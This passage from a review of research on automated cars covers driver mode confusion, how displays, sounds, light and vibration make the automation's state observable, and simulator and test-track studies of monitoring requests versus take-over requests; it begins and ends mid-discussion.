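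On another drive, as the car approached roadworks, it displayed a message that the unsupervised mode would end soon but gave no countdown. The driver happened to be watching the road and took over promptly when the request came. The researchers plausibly argue that a driver looking at a phone might have missed the message or assumed that "soon" left plenty of time, although they did not observe this.

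These tests show that people can misunderstand a real car in particular ways even after studying its manual, but not how often owners do so. The researchers examined two transitions in one car and did not estimate how likely any confusion was to cause a crash. They also say that their list of test situations was probably incomplete and that an assessor's experience with similar cars can affect the findings. A short test like this is best for finding problems that a larger study can then measure.

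### Drivers who do not know what their car has

All the drivers in Gothenburg had just heard which modes the car had, but owners may not know which modes their own cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. According to a published catalogue, all of these cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. But 17.1% of the respondents said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance.

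About 78% of respondents said they were very or fully confident in their answers about lane-keeping assistance, compared with 73% for adaptive cruise control, although respondents were wrong about lane keeping more often. People who were confident and correct tended to say they had used the feature or a dealer had explained it. Those who were doubtful and wrong more often said they had never tried it or had no information about it.

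Because every car in the survey had both features, the only mistake respondents could make was to overlook a feature. The survey could not detect people who think their car has assistance that it lacks. They may be in greater danger, because they may expect the car to steer or brake when it will not. An owner who has never switched on lane-keeping assistance is unlikely to rely on it, but may be surprised if the wheel moves. The respondents were also younger than typical owners of new cars, and the researchers checked a catalogue instead of the cars.

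A related study from Delft, *I don't know if I use it*, examined people who were unsure whether they used such features. They were more likely than drivers in general to be aged 18 to 29, to drive little and to have no car of their own. Uncertainty was greatest for adaptive cruise control. People may therefore know that their car has a feature without recognising when they are using it.

### Whether confusion fades with practice

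Drivers soon stop making some mistakes. The Gothenburg drivers were unsure of the mode only after their first take-over request, and Kim and colleagues report that accidental deactivations in Wilson's study also happened early. Several studies have found that drivers make fewer mode-related errors after training.

Other mistakes persist because drivers never find out what they did wrong. Some drivers in Gothenburg repeatedly switched off the supervised mode without discovering that they were doing it with their foot. Practice helps only if drivers can connect an action with its result, which is difficult when the car rejects an input without indicating why.

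Evidence from longer use is not especially reassuring. Mica Endsley, who defined situation awareness, kept a record of six months of driving a Tesla Model S, and van der Ploeg and colleagues report that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The automation lever was just below the turn signal lever, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. This is one person's experience with one car, but few drivers would have been better prepared. Novakazi and colleagues also cite a seven-month study of people with new cars, in which drivers' preconceptions continued to influence how they understood and used the assistance.

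In the Delft ownership survey, people who had owned their car for longer were more confident about which features it had, but not significantly more accurate. Each person answered the survey only once, so it did not track how anyone's knowledge changed over time. The pattern would be a problem if it also applied to modes, because a confident driver has less reason to look at the display.

Experience with one car can also mislead a driver in another. The BMW in the TNO tests returned to manual driving when its unsupervised mode ended. In the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, pressing the button to end unsupervised mode can switch the car to supervised assistance instead. A driver used to the S-Class could therefore expect the BMW to keep steering and let it drift out of its lane.

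## What makes the state of the automation easy to observe?

A driver who wrongly expects the car to keep steering needs a cue from the car to correct that belief before the car leaves its lane. The likelihood of correcting it in time depends on observability, which is how reliably a driver can tell the automation's state from the car's displays, sounds and behavior. In control engineering, a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. In a car, the driver must also notice those outputs, possibly while looking at a phone.

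Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call automation observable if the driver can detect or understand its status. That status includes the active mode and whether the car is receiving the information it needs, such as a clear view of the lane markings. They count the displays, the controls and the car's movements as parts of the interface.

Carsten and Martens set six goals for an interface. It should help drivers understand what they need to know about the car's abilities and status, produce the right amount of trust, keep attention at the right level, avoid surprises, provide comfort and be usable. These goals can conflict. One Tesla display drew the surrounding cars and lane markings in detail, which can reassure a driver that the car has detected them. But a driver supervising the car needs to know what it has missed, and has to look away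 from the road to find out. Carsten and Martens think the display would suit an unsupervised mode better.

Drivers can see what state the automation is in and still be unable to predict what the car will do. Carsten and Martens point out that a car may indicate that it has found the lane markings and then drive out of the lane.

### Comparing the car's states with what the display shows

Engineers can check part of an interface on paper, using a method Degani and Heymann developed. They list the machine's internal states and the events that move it between them. A display usually groups several states under one label, which the driver sees as a mode, so the engineers check whether the grouping hides a difference the driver needs to know about. In *Automated driving aids*, Heymann and Degani (2013) applied this kind of modelling to adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

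In *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, Eom and Lee (2015) allow two states to share a display label only if the same driver actions are available in both, and each action leads from the two states to next states that may also share a label. Otherwise, a driver can read the display correctly, take the same action on two occasions and get different results.

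When a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, for example, it waits in an "armed" state until they press the set button. After an interruption, it waits in a "cancelled" state until they press the resume button. Some makers display both states as "standby", so the driver can't tell from the label which button to press.

The Mercedes-Benz S-Class described earlier has a similar problem. Pressing the button that ends its unsupervised mode has two possible results:

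| What the driver selected beforehand | Status lights before the press | Mode after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance on | Turquoise | Supervised |
| Assistance off | Turquoise | Manual |

If the driver had only the lights to go by, the two states would fail the test. Designers can fix such a problem by labelling the states differently or by making the machine behave the same way in both. In the S-Class, they could show the next mode beside the button or make the button always lead to the same mode. Eom and Lee tried both approaches on adaptive cruise control and tested the results with drivers in a simulator. Changing the machine led to a simpler interface that was also safer, more effective and more acceptable to drivers.

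Their test could pass an interface that uses one label for both a supervised and an unsupervised mode, even though the driver must watch the road only in the supervised one. The test compares how the machine responds to the driver's actions, and both modes may respond to the brake, the wheel and the buttons in exactly the same way. Degani and Heymann's method also considers the user's tasks, so engineers who use it can require separate labels wherever the driver's duties differ.

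No formal check can detect an icon that is correct but too vague to understand. Eom and Lee note that finding such icons requires experiments with people. They cite a study by Furukawa and colleagues in which a clear display of the system's state greatly reduced mode confusion.

### Inferring the mode from cues

The formal method shows whether a driver could tell two states apart, but not how often they will. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) adds probabilities. A hidden Markov model describes something that moves between states that an observer cannot see directly, which here are the car's modes. At each step, mode *i* has a probability *a*ᵢⱼ of changing to mode *j*, and a probability *b*ᵢₖ of leading the driver to believe that mode *k* is active. For each mode, the *a* values add up to 1, and so do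 the *b* values. The observability of mode *i* is *b*ᵢᵢ, the probability that the driver believes mode *i* is active when it is.

Janssen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong belief. In a "false alarm", the driver thinks they need to act although the automation is doing the job. For example, they may watch the road in an unsupervised mode, which is harmless. In a "miss", the driver fails to act because they think the automation is on when it is off. Similarly, a driver may read in a supervised mode because they believe the unsupervised one is on.

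The model has been applied to a Tesla Model S, in which pulling a lever once starts adaptive cruise control and pulling it twice in quick succession also starts automated steering. If the car registers only one pull, the driver may sit back and wait for it to steer, then discover the mistake when the car fails to follow a bend.

With *N* modes and one extra category for anything the designers have overlooked, the model can have up to 2(*N* + 1)² probabilities, so a car with manual, supervised and unsupervised modes could need 32. Janssen and colleagues had no measured values for any of these, so for now the model is more useful for listing possible confusions than for predicting how common they are.

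It also leaves out how the driver arrives at a belief. Adding a cue, such as an icon, and updating the belief with Bayes' rule gives:

new belief in mode *j* = P(cue | *j*) × Σᵢ (old belief in mode *i*) × *a*ᵢⱼ ÷ P(cue)

The sum is the driver's expectation before noticing the cue. P(cue | *j*) is the probability of perceiving the cue in mode *j*. Dividing by P(cue), the cue's overall probability, makes the beliefs add up to 1.

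Suppose a driver was certain a few minutes ago that the unsupervised mode was on, and now thinks there is a 20% chance that the car has changed to the supervised mode. The table shows how different cues would affect that estimate. The figures are invented for illustration.

| What the driver perceives | Probability in the supervised mode | Probability in the unsupervised mode | Belief that the supervised mode is on |
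|---|---|---|---|
| An icon that is easy to mistake | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| An icon that is hard to mistake | 0.9 | 0.05 | 82% |
| Smooth automated steering | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| No tone, in a car that sounds one on entering the supervised mode | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1% |

For the first icon, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43. The driver has seen the correct icon and still thinks the unsupervised mode is more likely. Making the icon impossible to overlook would raise the 0.9 to 1, but would raise the driver's belief in the correct mode only to 0.45. Making the icon harder to confuse with the other mode's icon is much more effective, because it lowers the 0.3.

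The last row shows a risk of reliable warnings. A driver who has learned that a tone always marks a mode change will take silence as evidence that the mode hasn't changed. On the rare occasion when the mode changes and they miss the tone, they become more confident that the car is still in the old mode. Carsten and Martens similarly expect drivers to assume that the automation is working well unless it warns them. Drivers learn which signals to expect, although they don't calculate probabilities as the table does.

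### Icons and colours

Most measurements of how signals reach a busy driver come from experiments on take-over requests. Kim (2024) reviewed 25 of these experiments, all in simulators, in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, a Delft thesis that also includes the Gothenburg study. Interface changes significantly shortened take-over time in 17 comparisons, lengthened it in three and had no significant effect in eight. Those figures add up to 28, although Kim gives the total as 27.

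Three of the experiments compared visual signals, sound and vibration. Petermeijer and colleagues (2017) tested 101 people who were reading, making a call or watching a video. Politis and colleagues (2015) tested 21 people playing a game on a tablet, and Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested 20 people doing several activities, including watching a video.

| Experiment | What it timed | Visual only | Sound only | Vibration only | All three |
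|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petermeijer and colleagues | First steering or braking | 2.29 s | 1.54 s | 1.47 s | – |
| Politis and colleagues | Pressing a button | 6.91 s | 2.24 s | 2.85 s | 2.21 s |
| Yoon and colleagues | Hands on the wheel | 1.84 s | 1.61 s | 1.64 s | 1.26 s |

Drivers responded most slowly to visual signals in all three. The difference was less than a second in two of them but more than four seconds in the third, where drivers were playing on a tablet. An icon can show exactly which mode is active for as long as that mode lasts, but a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see it.

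Carsten and Martens recommend that a driver should be able to tell with one short glance whether a function is on. They found that several cars on sale around 2018 did not make changes in the automation's state obvious. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes-Benz E-Class, the steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when automated steering was switched on but not working properly. If no sound accompanied the change, a driver watching the road, as they should be, would notice it only by chance. When the steering assistance dropped out, some cars sounded a warning, some changed only the icon, and others sounded a warning only if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

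Brands also differed in how they warned drivers who let go of the wheel in a supervised mode. Carsten and Martens give these approximate times since the driver let go:

| Car | First visual warning | First sound | What the car did if the driver still did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | 4 s | 25–40 s | Switched off automated steering as the sound began |
| Volvo V90 | 12 s | 17 s | Switched off the assistance at 22 s |
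| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 30 s | 1 min | Eventually stopped in its lane |
| Tesla Model S | 3 min | 3 min 15 s | Braked 15 s later and disabled automated steering for the rest of the drive |

At the time, a minute without a warning meant little in the Tesla, whereas the Volvo's assistance would have switched off by then. Makers have since changed their designs.

Asking drivers to check the display more often is a poor solution. Carsten and Martens quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that when little happens on a source of information, even a highly motivated person cannot watch it for more than about half an hour. A mode icon that changes only a few times on a trip is such a source, and each look at it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

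The car can also show the message where the driver is already looking. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues with 44 drivers, the average response took 3.44 seconds when the take-over request appeared on the driver's smartphone as well as in the instrument panel, compared with 3.78 seconds without the smartphone. The difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because a sound accompanied the request in both conditions. Kim also reports that in a study by Wintersberger and colleagues, drivers trusted the car more when the request appeared on the device they were using.

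Augmented reality, which overlays symbols on the driver's view of the road, can help once the driver looks up. Kim found that none of the four experiments on it showed a significant effect on how soon drivers intervened, though it did affect what they did next. When Lorenz and colleagues marked the danger area ahead in red, a quarter of the drivers braked without changing lanes. When they marked a safe path in green, every driver steered around the obstacle and took much the same path.

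### Sound and speech

Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, as Bazilinskyy (2018) notes in *Auditory feedback for automated driving*. But a tone lasts a second, while the supervised mode may last half an hour. A driver who forgets the tone, or never learned what it means, still has to look at the display.

Speech can name the mode and tell the driver what to do. In a simulator study by Forster and colleagues with 17 drivers, adding a spoken explanation to a warning tone made drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner, but they did not look up sooner. Bazilinskyy had 2,669 people from 95 countries rate recordings of spoken take-over requests, and they perceived faster speech as more urgent and more commanding. People from India found a request in an Indian accent easier to understand than other people did. A message that is clear to a carmaker's test drivers may therefore be less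 clear to customers in other countries.

A continuous sound would solve the problem of transience. Bazilinskyy tested this on the road with 23 truck drivers, adding sounds that blended with the engine and wind noise and conveyed the status of adaptive cruise control, the truck's position in its lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The drivers understood the sounds easily, but they disliked the idea of hearing extra sounds all the time and preferred a silent cabin. Kim proposes using driving noise as part of a soundscape that brings the driver back for a planned take-over.

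Adding signals to a sound does not always help. When Roche and colleagues added a visual signal to a sound, the average time to intervene rose from 3.24 to 4.61 seconds. Drivers may have spent the extra time reading, which could be useful before a planned handover but dangerous before an urgent one. Drivers can also miss sounds, as some Tesla drivers did in Wilson's study.

### Light strips, vibration and movement

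Drivers can see a strip of coloured light along the dashboard or windscreen without looking directly at it. Yang and colleagues used one in a 2018 experiment with 50 drivers to show what the car was about to do and which hazards it had detected. With the light, drivers looked at the road more often and trusted the car more, but did not take over significantly sooner. In an earlier experiment by the same group, coloured light showing the state of the automation failed to speed up responses because participants misunderstood it. A strip can signal that something has changed, but drivers have to learn what each colour means.

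Vibration in the seat reaches a driver who is looking away and may also reach one wearing headphones. In the experiments by Petermeijer and Yoon, drivers responded to it about as fast as to sound. Vibration in the steering wheel or pedals is less suitable in an unsupervised mode because drivers may not be touching them.

Vibration can convey little detail. When Cohen-Lazry and colleagues vibrated one side of the seat to indicate which way to change lanes, drivers steered sooner and chose the correct direction more often. But when Bazilinskyy gave 24 drivers sounds and vibrations from the left, the right or both sides, almost all overtook a stationary vehicle on the left regardless. They would normally have overtaken on the left, so they may not have noticed the direction of the signal. Designers would have similar difficulty making one vibration pattern mean "watch the road" and another "take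 the wheel".

Drivers can also get information from the car's movement without looking. Carsten and Martens suggest that a driver may notice changed traffic by feeling the car slow down or speed up, and that the car could use deliberate jerks as signals. They did not test either idea. Movement is an ambiguous cue to the mode because a car brakes for traffic in every automated mode. A jerk would be a useful signal only if it felt different from ordinary braking and did not alarm the driver or the driver behind.

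### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

The displays described so far show which mode is on. Some researchers have also tried displaying how well the automation is working, so that the driver can prepare for a mode change.

In a simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), 57 people drove with or without a display that showed the automation's ability on a seven-level scale. According to Kim, drivers with the display took over significantly sooner when they had to. They also trusted the automation less when snow or fog reduced visibility, which was appropriate because the automation was less capable in those conditions. Kunze and colleagues (2019) showed 34 drivers the automation's uncertainty as an animated heartbeat with a number. Those drivers also took over sooner, but not significantly.

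*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-week simulator study in which 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 used a supervised mode. Some had a basic visual display, and the others had an interface with sounds, feedback through the steering wheel and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits.

For bends, the indicator is based on the limit to how much sideways acceleration automated steering can handle. A car travelling at speed *v* through a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 90 km/h (25 metres per second), a bend with a radius of 250 metres produces 2.5 m/s². If the limit were 2 m/s², a car with a map could warn the driver well before the bend, or slow to 72 km/h, which would reduce the acceleration to 1.6 m/s².

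The fuller interface improved drivers' attention, mode awareness and trust only in some situations. Drivers learned more about what the automation could not do, but did not necessarily drive better when it stopped. Similarly, drivers in Radlmayr's study performed no better after a display showed them why they had to take over. Monsaingeon and colleagues changed several features at once, so their experiment cannot show which change helped.

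A car can use a map to predict a bend or the end of a motorway, but not a dirty sensor. For unsupervised modes, Carsten and Martens recommend that the car warn the driver that it will not be able to cope, give the reason and count down to the take-over. A countdown would have been clearer than the BMW's message that its mode would end "soon". Carsten and Martens doubt the value of a "health bar" showing the automation's reliability, because a display of its current state cannot predict a failure a fraction of a second later. A driver who relied on a high reading might be less prepared for a sudden failure than one with no display.

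### Warnings that drivers learn to ignore

A display that warns early will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a car reaches a limit of its automation on one in every hundred stretches of road. Its display warns the driver before 95% of those stretches, and also on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 stretches, the driver gets 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Only about 16% of the warnings are correct, even though the display is wrong on only 5% of each kind of stretch. A driver who has had dozens of false warnings has good reason to ignore the next one.

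The designer can raise the threshold for a warning, but the car will then miss more of the real limits. The right threshold depends on the mode. A missed warning ought to do less harm in a supervised mode, where the driver should be watching anyway, than in an unsupervised mode, where the driver may have no other source of information.

Drivers also learn to ignore messages that are correct but don't require them to do anything. Cohen-Lazry and colleagues showed 16 drivers messages on the device they were using to play a game. The drivers looked at the road after about eight in ten messages about surrounding vehicles, but after only about two in ten messages about their own car's actions, such as speeding up. Neither kind of message changed how soon they took over. A notice that the car has entered a supervised mode is also a message about the car, so drivers may ignore it if it looks like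 a routine update.

More forceful warnings solve only part of the problem. Roche and Brandenburg found that drivers responded faster to an urgent-sounding request when they had seven seconds to act, but that the urgency made no significant difference when they had three. With so little time, drivers could probably see for themselves that the situation was urgent. If a car used its most urgent sound for every change of mode, drivers could not tell a routine change from an emergency.

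### Two modes that feel the same to ride in

Horiguchi and colleagues, whose work Eom and Lee summarise, found that people struggle to tell modes apart when the machine responds similarly in each. They described each mode of an adaptive cruise control system by how its outputs relate to its inputs, and used the distance between these descriptions to estimate how easily drivers would confuse the modes. They compared the estimates with results from a driving simulator. For modes with identical descriptions, they proposed adding an output that differs between them.

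The car can behave almost identically in a supervised and an unsupervised mode, since it steers, brakes and accelerates in both. Speed is sometimes a clue. If the unsupervised mode works only up to 60 km/h, a driver travelling at 100 km/h can rule it out. But below 60 km/h either mode could be on, and the change between modes often happens near that speed, as a traffic jam clears.

Furukawa and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control system with a low-speed and a high-speed mode, and found that drivers knew better which mode was on when the two speed ranges overlapped than when they were separate. This may be because the overlap let drivers choose when to change modes, so the mode did not switch as soon as the car crossed a speed boundary. Those drivers were still steering, however, so the result may not apply to someone who has been watching a film.

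When two modes feel the same, a display can distinguish them, but the driver then has almost no other evidence of which one is active. The experiments suggest using different signals for different purposes. A sound or vibration can make the driver look up, and speech can tell them to watch the road. An icon unlike the one for the unsupervised mode can then stay on for as long as they must keep watching. The message should also explain that the car is still steering, because a driver who hears only an alarm may grab the wheel. Some designs use a monitoring request for this purpose.

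The car can also make the modes easier to tell apart by interrupting what the driver is doing. In a 2019 experiment by Köhn and colleagues, drivers watched a film on a screen that showed the road ahead every 30 seconds. They took over sooner and were more aware of the traffic. A car could stop the film on entering the supervised mode, and the driver would be unlikely to miss that. Kim advises against blocking drivers' devices in every case, and recommends testing how blocking affects urgent take-overs before makers rely on it. The method also works only on screens that the car controls, so a driver reading a paperback would still depend on the sound, the voice or the seat.

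## Is it safer to ask the driver to supervise before taking over?

A car in an unsupervised mode can issue a monitoring request before any request to take over. The monitoring request tells the driver to watch the road while the car keeps steering, braking and accelerating. In the working group's terms, this moves the driver from out of the loop to on the loop. If a danger then appears, the driver should already be watching. If nothing happens, the car cancels the request and the driver can return to other activities, such as reading email.

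Monitoring requests and two-stage take-over requests both start with an early alert. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes them by what the driver has to do next. The driver always has to take over after the first stage of a two-stage request, but may only have to watch after a monitoring request. A two-stage request therefore suits a place where the driver will certainly have to take over, such as the end of a motorway, while a monitoring request suits a place where the driver might have to. For example, cameras and radar may detect a pedestrian only a few seconds before impact, but a map already shows every zebra crossing on the route, so the car can issue a monitoring request before there is a pedestrian to detect.

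*Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a person standing beside a motorway. The car can keep to its lane but can't predict whether the person will step into it. Handing over completely would take away automated steering that still works, usually unnecessarily, because most people at the roadside stay there. But Gold and colleagues also point out that a complete handover leaves no doubt about who is driving. A monitoring request loses some of that clarity because, while it lasts, the car is in effect in a supervised mode, which brings risks of mode confusion.

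### Two seconds of watching

Gold and colleagues tested monitoring requests in BMW's moving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled along a motorway at up to 120 km/h in an unsupervised mode, with a visual task to do on a screen. The car issued six monitoring requests, each six seconds before it reached something it could not judge. Nothing happened after four of the requests. After the other two, a danger developed two seconds later, which left four seconds to respond. Once, a person next to a broken-down car walked into the lane, and once a compressor on wheels rolled out of roadworks. Another 16 employees drove the same route manually.

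Gold and colleagues told half the drivers in the automated car to watch the road and the other half to hold the wheel as well. Not everyone obeyed, so the researchers grouped the drivers by what they actually did. They left out anyone who had noticed the situation before the request.

| | Watching only | Watching with hands on the wheel | Driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing about the danger | 10 of 33 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0 of 25 |
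| Average time from the start of the danger to steering or braking | 2.24 s | 1.94 s | 1.70 s |

Holding the wheel appears to help, but the evidence is weak. The differences in how many drivers failed to act (p = 0.087) and in response time (0.3 seconds, p = 0.158) could both be due to chance. Most drivers are also counted twice, once for each danger. Drivers chose whether to hold the wheel, so those who did may have been more cautious to begin with. Gold and colleagues note that moving a hand to the wheel takes about 0.3 seconds, so holding it may save that movement without making the decision any faster.

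They also compared these drivers with those in their earlier take-over experiment, who received only a take-over request. Those drivers intervened after 2.10 seconds with a five-second time budget and after 2.89 seconds with a seven-second one. Gold and colleagues therefore expected about 2.5 seconds for a six-second budget, and interpreted their overall average of 2.11 seconds as a small improvement. But the drivers in the new comparison had only four seconds from the start of the danger. Extending the earlier trend to a four-second budget gives about 1.7 seconds, so the 2.11-second average is no longer an improvement.

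A small benefit would not be surprising, because viewers of the motorway clips described earlier needed about three seconds just to place the surrounding cars in the correct lanes, and these drivers had two seconds before the danger began. The manual drivers had been watching all along, and in about a fifth of their encounters they moved away from the person or the roadworks before anything had happened. Gold and colleagues excluded these cases from the comparison, which made manual driving look less safe than it was.

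Nobody hit the simulated person, because the researchers had programmed it to stop one metre into the lane, where the car would just miss it. Some drivers who did nothing had expected the car to deal with the danger. Lu and colleagues say the experiment included a take-over request once the situation became critical, but Gold and colleagues don't mention one. If there was no request, the drivers had to decide for themselves when to act, as they would in any supervised mode.

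### Seven seconds of watching

Lu and colleagues gave drivers more time and directly compared a car that issued monitoring requests with one that issued only take-over requests. They recruited 41 people for a simulator study in Munich and analysed data from 38 of them. In each of the first two drives, the car approached five zebra crossings in town at 50 km/h while the driver played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet. At two of the five crossings, pedestrians walked out from behind a bus stop or a parked lorry.

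In one drive, the car sounded a gong 12 seconds before each crossing, said "Please monitor" and displayed a yellow eye. If pedestrians appeared, a take-over request followed five seconds before the car would have hit them, and the automation switched off at the same time. In the other drive, drivers received only the take-over request. Half of the drivers started with each version. A third drive, always the last, included a monitoring request but no take-over request when the pedestrians appeared.

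| | Monitoring request, then take-over request | Take-over request only | Monitoring request only (last drive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the crossing | 12 s, then 5 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| Eyes on the road when the take-over request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases | – |
| Start of braking after the pedestrians appeared | 1.86 s | 2.30 s | 2.37 s |
| Closest approach, as time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s | 1.98 s |
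| Collisions | 0 | 1, deliberate | 3 |

In the first two drives, the monitoring request worked as intended. Drivers looked at the road an average of 1.85 seconds after it, and every driver averaged under four seconds. On average, they had a hand on the wheel 0.4 seconds before the take-over request, although the car had not asked them to hold it. Without the monitoring request, they took hold of the wheel 2.6 seconds after the take-over request. The one collision in these drives happened because the driver wanted to see whether the car would brake by itself.

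Braking 0.44 seconds sooner at 50 km/h stops the car about six metres shorter. Lu and colleagues calculate that under hard braking it would reduce the speed of an impact by a further 13 km/h, which could decide whether a pedestrian survives. With the monitoring request, drivers braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 crossings that had no pedestrians. They also reported a lower workload and more trust with the request, and 31 of the 38 preferred it.

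However, the monitoring request also gave drivers seven more seconds of notice, so the experiment can't show whether they braked sooner because they had been supervising or because they had been warned earlier. A take-over request 12 seconds before the crossing might have worked as well or better, but the researchers didn't test this.

The comparison is still useful to a carmaker choosing between the two designs. Twelve seconds before a crossing, a real car may not be able to predict whether anyone is about to step out. If it had to hand over that early, it would do so at all five crossings instead of two, and drivers might find the unsupervised mode pointless. A monitoring request gives drivers the extra notice but only requires them to look up. Drivers also still used the mode as intended. Between crossings, they looked at the road about 18% of the time with monitoring requests and 16%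 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### When the take-over request never comes

The last drive tested what happens if the car asks the driver to watch and then fails to detect the danger. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they were relying on the take-over request. The researchers had told everyone before the experiment that this request would come only if the car detected the danger.

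With so few drivers, the true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 21%. The braking times of the other 35 drivers are more informative. After seven seconds of watching, but with no take-over request, they began braking 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared. This was about as late as when they had received a take-over request in the middle of a game, without watching first. Lu and colleagues did not test this comparison, but it suggests that most of the benefit in the earlier drive came from the two signals together.

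The order of the drives complicates this result. By the last drive, everyone had met pedestrians at four crossings and received a take-over request each time, so they had in effect learned to brake when they heard the beep. Drivers who had never received those requests might have watched the pedestrians more closely. Practice should have made drivers brake sooner, and in the drive with both signals they did brake sooner at the second set of pedestrians than at the first. That makes the later braking in the last drive more striking, but because this drive always came third, the study cannot show how much of the delay was due to learned reliance on the beep. In the earlier drives, the car also slowed slightly when the automation switched off, and the absence of that cue in the last drive may have added to the delay.

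The monitoring request gave 35 people a chance to stop that they probably would not have had otherwise. With no signal, most drivers would have been looking at a game when the pedestrians stepped out. The three collisions therefore do not mean that a monitoring request makes a car more dangerous when its sensors fail.

### Whether drivers keep responding

A monitoring request protects the driver only if they respond to it, and most requests will turn out to be unnecessary. In *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) used videos of the drive that had both signals to rate how well each driver prepared for a take-over in the seven seconds after a monitoring request. The hand scale ran from holding the tablet to touching the wheel, and the foot scale ran from resting far from the pedals to hovering over the brake.

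Every driver looked up at every request. On average, they started to look up after 0.7 seconds, to move their hands after 2.1 seconds and to move a foot after 3.2 seconds, though many didn't move their feet at all. How much they prepared seemed to depend on what had happened at earlier crossings. At the third request, all the drivers who had already taken over twice had their hands and feet ready. Of those who had received two requests and met no pedestrians, three of six had their hands ready and none of four had their feet ready. These groups are far too small to prove anything, but the pattern resembles the false-alarm effect found with other warnings.

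It may be milder for monitoring requests. Zhang and colleagues distinguish false alarms, which result from detection errors, from unnecessary alarms, in which the threat was real but came to nothing. They cite a 2007 experiment by Lees and Lee in which unnecessary collision warnings did not make drivers less willing to respond, apparently because drivers could see why the warnings were given. A driver who looks up and sees an empty zebra crossing can likewise see the reason for the request.

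Drivers probably obeyed the requests more readily in this experiment than they would in everyday driving. The drive lasted only 14 minutes, researchers were recording them, and two of the five requests led to a take-over. On a real route through a town, a driver might pass hundreds of crossings without having to take over. Even in the short drive, a few drivers kept playing their game for a moment after the request, and some went back to it before the car had passed the crossing.

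Drivers with a foot over the brake also braked sooner, taking 1.2 seconds at the second take-over compared with 2.0 seconds for drivers whose feet were far from the pedals. The shorter movement probably explains part of the difference, but alert drivers may both prepare more and brake faster. Designers could test whether foot position itself helps by having the car ask drivers to keep a foot near the brake, since in Lu and colleagues' experiment it asked only for their attention.

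### Why watching may not lead to acting

The drivers who hit the pedestrians were looking at them. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and Tivesten, 2018) reports a similar result from a larger and more realistic experiment on a test track near Gothenburg, where 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object in the lane while looking at it. Victor and Tivesten conclude that supervising is partly cognitive, because as well as looking at the threat or holding the wheel, the driver has to understand that they need to act.

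*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers second by second. All were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. They supervised a Wizard-of-Oz car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly. Beforehand, the researchers told them what the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. If drivers looked away too much, the car reminded them to watch the road.

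The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could see it briefly from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The vehicle ahead then hid it until swerving out of the lane about three seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Almost all the drivers showed surprise on seeing the object, and all but one looked at the road continuously for the last two seconds. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer.

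Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout the drive. Nine of them crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go (26%). Among the 60 drivers who had received the same training, those who had to hold the wheel steered away no sooner than those who didn't. This fits the suspicion that in Gold and colleagues' experiment, holding the wheel only saved drivers from having to move their hands to it. Holding the wheel may still help in other situations. It may let drivers correct a sudden steering error by reflex, and a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues found that drivers dealt better with a car drifting out of its lane if the car had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to watch.

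Trust was a better guide to who crashed. After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Almost all who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them it would not. The crash itself may have influenced the ratings, because drivers who had just hit an inflatable car had a reason to say they trusted the automation.

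Pipkorn and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the brain uses predictions. An object grows in the driver's view as the car approaches it. A driver who expects to have to avoid the object reacts as soon as it grows faster than they find acceptable. A driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more growth, because in their experience the car brakes late but does brake. By the time the object is too large to fit that expectation, there may be no room left to steer. High-trust drivers did steer later, 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. But 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the object, so trust can't be the whole explanation. An earlier analysis found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour.

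A later experiment on the same track suggests that drivers' beliefs about their role matter a great deal. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022), the test of early take-over requests described earlier, used the same manoeuvre with the inflatable car. The table compares the drivers in that test with the supervising drivers who also faced the inflatable car.

| What the driver had been using | Warning | Drivers | Crashed |
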